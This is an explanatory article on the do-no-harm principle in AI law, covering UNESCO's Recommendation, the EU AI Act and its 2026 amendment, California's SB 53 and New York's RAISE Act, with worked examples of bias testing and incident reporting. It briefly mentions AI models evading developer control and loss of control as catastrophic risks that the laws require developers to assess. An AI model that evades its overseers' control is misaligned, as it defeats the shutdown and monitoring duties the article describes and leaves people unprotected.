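# The do-no-harm principle in AI regulation: risk assessment, shutdown and incident reporting

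## What a duty to do no harm means in AI law

In AI regulation, the do-no-harm principle is the duty of those who build or use artificial intelligence not to cause harm and to take steps to prevent it. Legislators have worked mostly on prevention. An official can check whether a company assessed a product's risks before selling it, whether anyone is able to stop the product, and whether the company monitors it in use and reports what goes wrong, but cannot inspect a company for "not causing harm". The European Union, California and New York have each written at least two of these three preventive duties into law since 2024. Lawyers call a duty *ex ante*, "before the event", when it applies before a company sells a system or puts it into use, whereas a claim for damages comes afterwards.

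### From medicine to UNESCO

The do-no-harm principle comes from medical ethics. The Hippocratic treatise *Epidemics* advised physicians to help, or at least to do no harm. In 1979 the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, gave the idea its modern name, non-maleficence, and set it beside respect for autonomy, beneficence and justice. They treated none of the four as absolute. Surgery and chemotherapy both injure the patient, but they are good medicine when the expected benefit justifies the injury and the doctor takes care to keep it small.

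When "do no harm" moved from medicine to AI, it became a set of procedures, partly because a software company can't weigh harm against benefit for each patient as a doctor can. The company sells the same system to a thousand hospitals and never meets the patients, so it has to look for harms in advance, across a whole population.

The change is visible within UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's General Conference adopted in November 2021. Its preamble cites the 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights among its forerunners. Paragraph 14, in the chapter on values, is close to a flat prohibition on harming or subordinating any human being or community, whether physically, economically, socially, politically, culturally or mentally, at any stage of an AI system's life. Paragraphs 25 and 26, in the chapter on principles,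 are headed "Proportionality and Do No Harm" and are much more practical.

Under paragraph 25, nothing done with an AI system may go beyond what a legitimate aim requires. If people, human rights, society or the environment could be harmed, there should be procedures for risk assessment and measures "to preclude the occurrence of such harm". Paragraph 26 adds three tests for deciding whether to use AI: the method must be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, must not violate human rights, and must suit its context and rest on rigorous science. A human must make the final determination when a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

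Paragraph 36 repeats that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, but adds the qualification "as a rule". The qualification matters for devices such as an implanted defibrillator, which has seconds to decide whether to shock a failing heart, so no human could approve each shock. People make their decision earlier, when they approve the device and when the patient accepts it.

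The two do-no-harm paragraphs in UNESCO's Recommendation lack two things a law would need. The drafters wrote that risk assessment and preventive measures "should be ensured" without naming who must ensure them. They also included monitoring (in paragraph 12), but neither do-no-harm paragraph includes a duty to be able to stop a system. The Recommendation is not binding, and states apply it voluntarily. UNESCO followed it with a questionnaire for AI projects, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), whose opening questions include a set on "Proportionality Screening and Do No Harm".

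### Precaution, negligence and strict liability

Three other legal ideas resemble the do-no-harm principle, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose the radiologists in a group of hospitals miss 500 tumours a year. A company sells the hospitals a diagnostic system that helps the radiologists find 200 of those tumours. But the system also gives a false all-clear to 20 patients whose tumours the radiologists would have caught, and the radiologists trust it and send these patients home. The hospitals now miss 320 tumours a year.

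If "do no harm" were a flat prohibition, it would keep the system out of hospitals to protect the 20 people who would get false all-clears, and 180 more people would go undiagnosed each year. Proportionality rules out that reading, but the gain of 180 does not discharge the company's duty. Before selling the system, the company must check whether the 20 have something in common, such as an older make of scanner or a rare type of tumour. If the false all-clears cluster on one scanner, having a person also read its scans might prevent most of them at little cost. A company that never checked has broken the duty even if, by luck, nobody is harmed.

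*Precaution* means acting under scientific uncertainty. It applies earlier, when the company has tested the system in one hospital and nobody knows whether the results will hold elsewhere. A cautious regulator may then restrict the system to trials without proof that it injures anyone. Once good trials have established the figures of 200 and 20, precaution matters little, but the duty to prevent the 20 injuries still applies in full. Precaution also harms patients, because each year of delay means 180 fewer diagnoses. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the same dilemma for advanced AI in a passage quoted in a California State Assembly bill analysis. Early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may "make mitigation impossible". The EU's rules reflect both precaution and the duty to prevent harm.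 Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* attributes the Act's ex ante controls to precaution and proportionality together.

A court can find a company liable for *negligence* only after someone has been injured, however careless the company was. When one of the 20 patients sues, the judge asks whether the company behaved as a reasonable company would have. If it tested carefully and warned the hospitals about older scanners, the patient loses despite the injury. If it was careless, the patient must still prove that the carelessness caused the late diagnosis.

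American legislators have borrowed this vocabulary for regulation. In the opening findings of California's SB 53 (reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature declared that collective safety depends in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's legislators used nearly the same sentence. In both states this sentence states intent, and the enforceable duties that follow it concern documents and reports. A federal bill may go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to put AI firms under a duty of care.

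Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the injuries however careful it was. Actual rules are narrower, and the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, still requires the injured person to show a defect. But strict liability doesn't forbid the sale. If the profits exceed the payments, the company may keep selling the system unchanged, accepting 20 late diagnoses a year and paying for them. Under the do-no-harm principle, the company should have arranged a second reading if one would have spared those patients, even if it pays for their injuries.

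### The argument for acting beforehand

Why should the state impose duties before anyone has suffered harm? The case for doing so has four premises.

1. Whoever creates a serious risk must act to prevent the harm.
2. Compensation afterwards is not enough where the harm is irreversible or hard to trace.
3. Checks at the design stage miss some failures, so someone must watch the system in use.
4. Watching prevents harm only if someone can stop the system.

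If all four conditions hold, a company must assess an AI system's risks before release, monitor the system afterwards, and have a shutdown capability, meaning the technical and organisational ability to slow, suspend or stop it.

Few people dispute the first premise as a moral claim, but it is unclear whom "whoever" covers. In the hospital case, three parties may have created the risk: the laboratory that trained an underlying model, the company that built the diagnostic system on it, and the hospitals that let tired radiologists rely on its answers. UNESCO's drafters wrote that responsibility should correspond to each actor's role in the life of the system, which is sensible but leaves the roles undefined. Defining them was one of the EU legislators' first tasks.

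Critics attack the claim about compensation, and they have a good argument. A company that must pay for every injury it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents, without an official telling it how. Insurers add to the pressure by charging careless clients more. Liability also spares harmless products, whereas an ex ante duty puts the same paperwork on every company within its scope. EU legislators supplied evidence for this side in the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. They conceded that late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

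The reply is that damages deter a company only when it has to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the false all-clears will cause injuries worth €10 million, and second readings to prevent them would cost €3 million. A company that is certain to pay for the injuries will buy the second readings. But if only one victim in five discovers what happened and can prove it, the company expects to pay €2 million, so it saves money by letting the injuries happen. A court could multiply the damages by five to correct for this, but it would have to know how many victims never sued.

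Some people harmed by AI may realistically never come forward. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell, for example, whether a job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. Rejected applicants may not even suspect that they have a claim.

Liability also deters less when a disaster could cost more than the company owns, because shareholders lose no more in a disaster that bankrupts the company than in one ten times worse. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave two reasons for regulation, that some injurers cannot pay for the harm they cause and that some escape being sued. He weighed these against the advantages of liability, which has lower administrative costs and relies on companies, who know their own risks better than regulators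 do. He concluded that liability and regulation often work best together.

Irreversibility, the other half of the premise, is a weaker reason for ex ante duties than it seems. Compensation cannot reverse a death, but the prospect of paying it can make a company more cautious and so prevent some deaths. The case for ex ante duties therefore rests mainly on harms that victims cannot trace and harms that companies cannot pay for. The critics are right that liability is enough for a modest harm with an obvious cause, such as a shop's chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund. EU law largely fits this limit, since the Commission considers that most AI systems pose little or no risk, and the Act's strictest duties apply to a minority of them.

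The need to monitor systems in use is easier to show. The EU's definition of an AI system covers systems that adapt after deployment, and even when a system stays the same, the conditions in which it is used can change. If the hospitals buy a new make of scanner two years after the sale, false all-clears may rise from 20 a year to 60. Tests before the sale could not have included that scanner because it did not yet exist.

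The last premise, that watching is useless unless someone can stop the system, is a little too strong. Hospitals that hear about the new scanner can send its scans to human readers, the company can issue a correction, and a published report can warn other hospitals. These steps don't require switching the whole system off, which would bring back the 180 missed tumours a year. The premise holds if "stopping" includes suspending a single function or a single group of users. It then implies a duty to be *able* to stop the system, but whether to do so still depends on the harm stopping would cause.

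### Three laws

The EU AI Act deals with the problem of many authors by assigning them roles. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A *deployer* is an organisation or professional that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal use. The diagnostic company is therefore a provider and the hospital group is a deployer. A hospital that built a system for its own wards would be both.

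A *general-purpose model* can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own systems. If the diagnostic company uses another firm's large language model to write its reports, that firm is the provider of the model and the diagnostic company is the provider of the system. The EU classes the most capable models as general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this category based on the computing power used to train it.

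The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains all three duties for high-risk AI systems, which face its strictest duties short of a ban because of their purpose or the product they are part of. Providers must manage risks before release, but Article 9 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits this to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce, and it allows some risk to remain. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's text, the people who oversee a system must be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. After release, providers must collect experience from use and report serious incidents, which include a single death or serious harm to one person's health. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also assess risks and report serious incidents,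 but the stop-button rule covers only high-risk systems. The amendment of July 2026 kept this structure and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, moved the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028.

California's **SB 53** applies to far fewer companies. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and binds *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Every frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death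 or serious injury. The duty to assess risk is weaker than in Europe. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with such risks. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have done so, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must cover its response to critical safety incidents, and the developer may choose to include a shutdown plan.

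Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The harm to the 20 patients with a late diagnosis is far outside this definition, whatever the size of the model behind the system. European and American legislators have applied the same principle to different kinds of harm.

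New York's **RAISE Act** closely resembles California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and that New York's exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. New York's wording is sometimes stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risk, and a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.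 Here too, developers must assess and report but need not build a shutdown capability. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact, so it in effect keeps liability alongside regulation, as Shavell advised.

The American rules may not last. Illinois has since passed its own frontier-AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's, but members of Congress have drafted bills to override such laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override them, but it would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, which neither California nor New York has taken.

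## Which AI systems count as high-risk, and from what date

Legislators use two tests to decide which AI companies bear these duties. The EU mostly goes by what a system is for, so even a small program that sorts job applications can come with heavy duties. California and New York go by how much computing power was used to train a model, whatever people later do with it.

### The EU's two lists

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk through either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a *safety component* of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a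 smart thermostat that learns a household's routine normally falls outside this category, because its failure means a cold room or a higher bill. The hospitals' diagnostic system is a medical device, so it will be high-risk if, like most diagnostic software, it needs an outside assessment.

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entries are quite specific, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They cover credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not fraud detection or the pricing of car insurance. For the police, the list includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.

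Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. This exception can apply in four situations: the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a single format; it improves work that a person has already finished; it looks for departures from past decisions without replacing the human assessment; or it does preparatory work for an assessment. But a listed system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating personal traits such as their performance at work, is always high-risk. Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. If they decide it does, they must record their reasoning before the sale, enter the system in an EU database and show the record to the authorities on request.

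### Computing power as a test

The EU also counts computing power, but only for general-purpose models. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Engineers estimate this figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold.

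A company can make this calculation before training starts, and nobody has to judge what the model can do. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. As training methods improve, the same computing power yields a more capable model each year, and a company can make a small model more capable by training it on a large model's answers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines *high-impact AI* as systems that operate in listed fields and may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring and lending. The list resembles Annex III of the EU AI Act, but Korea also requires the potential effect on people, whereas in the EU a listed system is high-risk unless its provider can point to an exception. A Korean company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to decide.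 Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Union amended the definition of a safety component through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The old definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Legislators thought this too vague and feared it would make harmless systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety matters such as optimisation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) reverses this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

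Together, the two paragraphs narrow the category only a little, since an optimisation tool that cannot hurt anyone hardly counted as a safety component before. Property may be an exception, because the general definition still mentions it but Article 6(1b) does not. An optimisation tool whose failure could only damage equipment therefore seems to fall outside the category.

Legislators moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so machinery is exempt from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

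The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and by a year to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The reason given in the recitals is again that the standards and national authorities were late. Without the standards, the law firm Cooley explains, companies could not be sure how to show that they complied. In a presentation to national delegations (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025), the Commission admitted that the old timetable "did not match the time required" for the preparations. It had first proposed a flexible start, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

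### The case against the delay

The delay leaves job applicants, borrowers and asylum seekers without the Act's protection for another sixteen months, because public bodies missed their own deadlines. Companies that prepared on time gain nothing from it. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee EU privacy law, voiced concern and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

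The delay matters more because of Article 111(2), which exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the start date. According to the Omnibus's recitals, selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still sell it in 2031 without meeting any of the high-risk duties. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a redesign would make it safer.

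Supporters of the delay can answer that the original Act had the same exemption with an earlier date, and that few software companies can leave a product unchanged for years. They are also right that a provider can't sensibly prove its system is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy. But this argument applies only to duties that depend on technical standards. A company can register a system, keep its logs or report a death without such standards, so legislators could have let those duties start in 2026.

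### Must anyone report an incident today?

Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls, a use listed in Annex III. In December 2026 the software ranks a call about a heart attack last, and the caller dies. Must the company report the death?

The duty to report serious incidents appears to apply from 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave the same month before the Omnibus. Amended Article 113 seems to confirm the date, because it applies the whole Act from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions, none of which mentions Article 73 or the chapter that contains it.

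But Article 73 binds "providers of high-risk AI systems", and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, does not apply to emergency-call software until 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 73 is in force but binds no one. Article 111(2) leads to the same result because it exempts systems already on the market from the entire Regulation. The company therefore does not have to report the death under the AI Act.

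Legislators did not expressly postpone Article 73, but they probably meant it to wait for Article 6. Annex III is not enough on its own, because without Article 6 nobody can tell which listed systems fall under an exception. Legislators also gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, a duty in the same chapter as Article 73. That deadline makes sense only if they expected providers to begin the monitoring in December 2027. No court has ruled on the point, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

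The table sets out the position in December 2026, with the EU dates from Articles 111 and 113.

| Who | Duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone selling or using AI in the EU for a banned practice | Prohibitions | 2 February 2025; for sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation; for models with systemic risk, also risk assessment and incident reports | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 |
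| Providers and deployers of Annex III systems | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers and deployers of Annex I systems | High-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Frontier developers in California | Risk frameworks (large developers) and incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| Frontier developers in New York | Risk frameworks (large developers) and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Operators of high-impact AI in South Korea | Risk management and human oversight | 22 January 2026 |

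The makers of the largest models already have reporting duties in the EU, while the makers of hiring and emergency-call software do not. Older laws fill part of the gap. Medical-device law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, and data protection law limits what employers may do with applicants' data.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose an employer pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate candidates, so whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on what its provider intended. The European Commission would look at everything the provider has published. If the provider presents the chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes hiring and it is high-risk. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements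 show recruiters using the chatbot.

The exceptions don't apply either, because ranking people by their likely performance is profiling. The law firm Cuatrecasas also notes that, under the draft guidelines, a tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not merely preparatory. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), having a manager make the final choice is not enough if the tool materially influences the decision.

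If the provider has clearly and consistently ruled out use in hiring, responsibility can shift to the employer. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its system should not become high-risk. An employer could then have to carry out a full risk assessment of a model it knows almost nothing about. In practice it would have to stop using the chatbot to rank applicants. That may be the right result, but a small firm may not realise that it has become a provider.

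A manufacturer sells a factory press with software that adjusts its speed to save energy. If a fault could make the press close while a worker's hand is inside, Article 6(1b) makes the software a safety component, even though Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it because saving energy is not a safety function. The Commission's draft gives the example of a program that tunes a domestic gas burner for efficiency and could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed.

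The software is high-risk only if machinery law also requires an outside assessment of the press, and many machines do not need one. Even then, the manufacturer's detailed duties will come from the Commission's future rules under the Machinery Regulation, because machinery is now in Section B. The Omnibus requires those rules to match the AI Act. If they do, the workers lose little protection, but nobody can check this until the rules exist.

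The result changes if the factory buys separate software that assigns workers to machines based on how fast each worker is. The software is high-risk from December 2027, even though it is not a component of any machine, because Annex III lists systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour.

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations falls just below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But if testers find it as good at helping to design pathogens as models ten times the size, the Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Conversely, a company whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk.

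California and New York cannot designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, whatever testers find. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore outside both state laws, although the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. Californian officials must review the definition every year from 2027, but they can only recommend changes to the legislature. A fixed threshold gives companies certainty, but it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training improves. The EU handles this problem better by combining a threshold with a power to designate models below it, provided that someone tests those models.

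### Evidence for the lists

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers criticised the AI Act for relying too little on empirical evidence and for sorting systems into fixed categories without weighing their risks against their benefits. The insurance entries illustrate the problem, because life and health are the only types of insurance on the high-risk list, even though a delivery driver can lose a job over wrongly priced car insurance.

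Defenders of the list can reply that legislators who want to prevent harm can't wait for statistics on it. Article 7 also requires the Commission to weigh evidence when it updates Annex III, including harm that has already occurred, how many people a system could affect, whether they can opt out, and the benefits of using it. The Commission may remove a system that no longer poses a significant risk, but only if removing it does not lower overall protection.

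This reply justifies a provisional list, but the Commission has limited power to correct it. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering a harmful use outside them would require new legislation. The Commission must review the list every year. Reports of serious incidents would be among the best evidence for that review, but providers of Annex III systems will not have to file any before December 2027.

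## Assessing risk before a system is released

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to look for harms before anyone has reported one. A provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, and must test the system before the first sale. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

The following example illustrates the steps with invented numbers. A software company wants to sell employers a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and selects the ones to interview. Like other tools that evaluate candidates, it is high-risk.

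### Article 9 step by step

The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. Discrimination is clearly foreseeable, since Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. To test for it, the provider runs the tool on 2,000 past applications, half from an ethnic majority (group A) and half from a minority (group B). The tool selects 200 people from group A (20%) and 140 from group B (14%), so group B's selection rate is 0.70 times group A's.

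Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. If 10,000 people from group B apply through the tool each year, a gap of six percentage points means 600 fewer interviews than they would get at group A's rate. The estimate must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as employers using the recruitment tool's scores to decide whom to dismiss.

Providers can't ignore a misuse they foresee, even though the step in Article 9 on choosing measures refers only to the risks of intended use. A later paragraph of the article requires them to reduce by design, as far as technically feasible, all the risks they have identified and evaluated.

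Once employers are using the tool, the provider must add what it learns from monitoring to the risk assessment. A new product has no such data, so this step matters from the second assessment onwards.

The provider then chooses its measures in the order that Article 9 sets. It must first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, then add controls for what it can't remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. In the example, the company discovers that its tool favours applicants who live near the warehouse, because nearby workers stayed longer in the past. Few members of group B live nearby. Because design comes first, the company removes distance to the warehouse from the data and retrains the tool, although a warning in the manual would be cheaper.

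The provider must test the new version against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. Fairness can be measured in dozens of ways, so a company that chose a metric after seeing the results could nearly always find one that its product passes. This company decided at the start that the ratio must be at least 0.80, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. It took the 0.80 figure from an American rule of thumb for hiring, because the AI Act contains no number.

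For the retest, the company uses 4,000 new applications from each group. The tool selects 760 people from group A (19%) and 680 from group B (17%), so the ratio rises to 0.89. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.81/760 + 0.83/680), or about 0.048, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.98. The tool passes because the whole interval is above the company's threshold. With only 1,000 applications from each group, the same rates would have given an interval from 0.74 to 1.08, and the company could not have ruled out a ratio below the threshold.

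The upper end of the interval is below 1, so the remaining gap of two points is probably real. Because of it, group B would get about 200 fewer interviews a year. The company must judge whether this residual risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to try to reduce the risk further, perhaps by looking for other data that stand in for ethnicity, and then assess it again. If it is, the company should tell employers about the gap and monitor whether it grows.

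To detect bias between groups, a company needs to know who belongs to which group. Ethnicity is sensitive data under EU privacy law, but providers may use it to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. In July 2026 the European Union moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The company must keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

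Applicants may also decline to state their ethnicity. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an audit with such gaps may not show whether a disparity has really changed. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 group B applicants in the retest left the question blank, and the tool selected only 80 of them. It selected 600 of the other 3,000, or 20%. Seeing only those 3,000, the company would conclude that group B now does slightly better than group A, although the real gap is still two points. An honest test report therefore has to include the number of applicants whose group is unknown.

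### Who checks the provider's work

The results go into the technical documentation, a file that the provider must draw up before selling the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the file to contain a detailed description of the risk management system, the metrics and why they are appropriate, the system's accuracy for particular groups, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The file must also record trade-offs, for example if removing the distance made the hiring tool worse at predicting who would stay. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

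Once the file is complete, the provider needs a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, education, credit and policing, assess their own systems without an outside inspector. In this procedure, called internal control and set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products) complies with the Act. It also examines its technical documentation and confirms that development and monitoring match what the documentation describes.

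In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may certify itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The harmonised standards are late, so until they are available or the Commission issues its own specifications, a maker of face-recognition software has to undergo an outside assessment, while a maker of hiring software does not.

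AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, goes through the assessment procedure in the law for that product. An outside body usually takes part, although some laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) mapped these procedures and found that several did not include an audit of the manufacturer's quality management. The amended Article 43, published a week after the study, requires such an audit.

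Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, also criticized the use of outside-assessment rules to decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, because legislators mostly wrote those rules without considering the dangers AI might add. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, need no outside assessment, so software made to order for one patient's diagnosis could escape the high-risk duties even if an error could kill the patient. The amendment does not address this criticism.

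A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Until it does, the company in the example chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the remaining gap is acceptable and signs the declaration that its tool complies.

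### Three assessments that are easy to confuse

The provider assesses a product that many customers will use. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a separate *fundamental rights impact assessment* of their own use of the system. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment covers a whole project, including the decision to use AI at all.

| | Risk management (Article 9) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Ethical Impact Assessment (UNESCO) |
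|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Mainly public bodies that buy or develop AI |
| When | Before sale, then throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates | From the planning of a project |
| Main subject | Risks of the system that its provider can reduce | Risks to the people affected by this deployer's use | Whether AI is justified, and its effects on people, society and the environment |
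| Who receives it | Authorities on request, and a notified body if one takes part | The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market | Whoever the project team chooses |
| Binding? | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, from December 2027 | No |

A city council using the hiring tool must carry out an Article 27 assessment, but the warehouse company that buys the same tool does not have to, because it is a private employer and provides no public service. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the council to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, which groups the tool could affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. The council might notice that many local applicants have foreign qualifications, which rarely appeared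 in the provider's test data.

Exempting the private employer is hard to justify, because a rejected applicant loses the same chance of a job and a logistics company may hire more people than the council does. Data protection law partly makes up for this exemption. It generally requires an impact assessment before an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. But that assessment starts from how the employer processes personal data, so assessors can more easily miss a poor complaints procedure.

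The July 2026 amendment made the Article 27 assessment easier to write. A deployer that has already answered a question in its data protection assessment may refer to that answer or copy it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must provide a questionnaire with room for such references. Deployers still have to cover all six subjects.

UNESCO's questionnaire starts earlier, by asking project teams in its section on proportionality to consider whether a method without AI could achieve the same aim. Neither Article 9 nor Article 27 requires this. The council might find that it receives only 80 applications a month, which two members of staff could read.

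### Safety frameworks for frontier models

Developers of the largest general-purpose models cannot list the risks of each use, because their models have no single intended purpose. They mostly test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk can show how they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories write two kinds of document. A *Safety and Security Framework* covers the whole company and sets out how it identifies systemic risks, which levels of capability require which safeguards, and who makes the decisions. A *Model Report* applies the framework to one model. It contains the tests, their results, the safeguards and the provider's reasons for considering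 the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office should normally have the report by the time the model goes on the market. Every signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

Suppose a company's framework defines a critical level as the point at which a model gives novices substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The company would test each new model for this ability before release. If a model reached the level, the company would have to add the safeguards listed in the framework, such as stronger filters and better protection against theft of the model.

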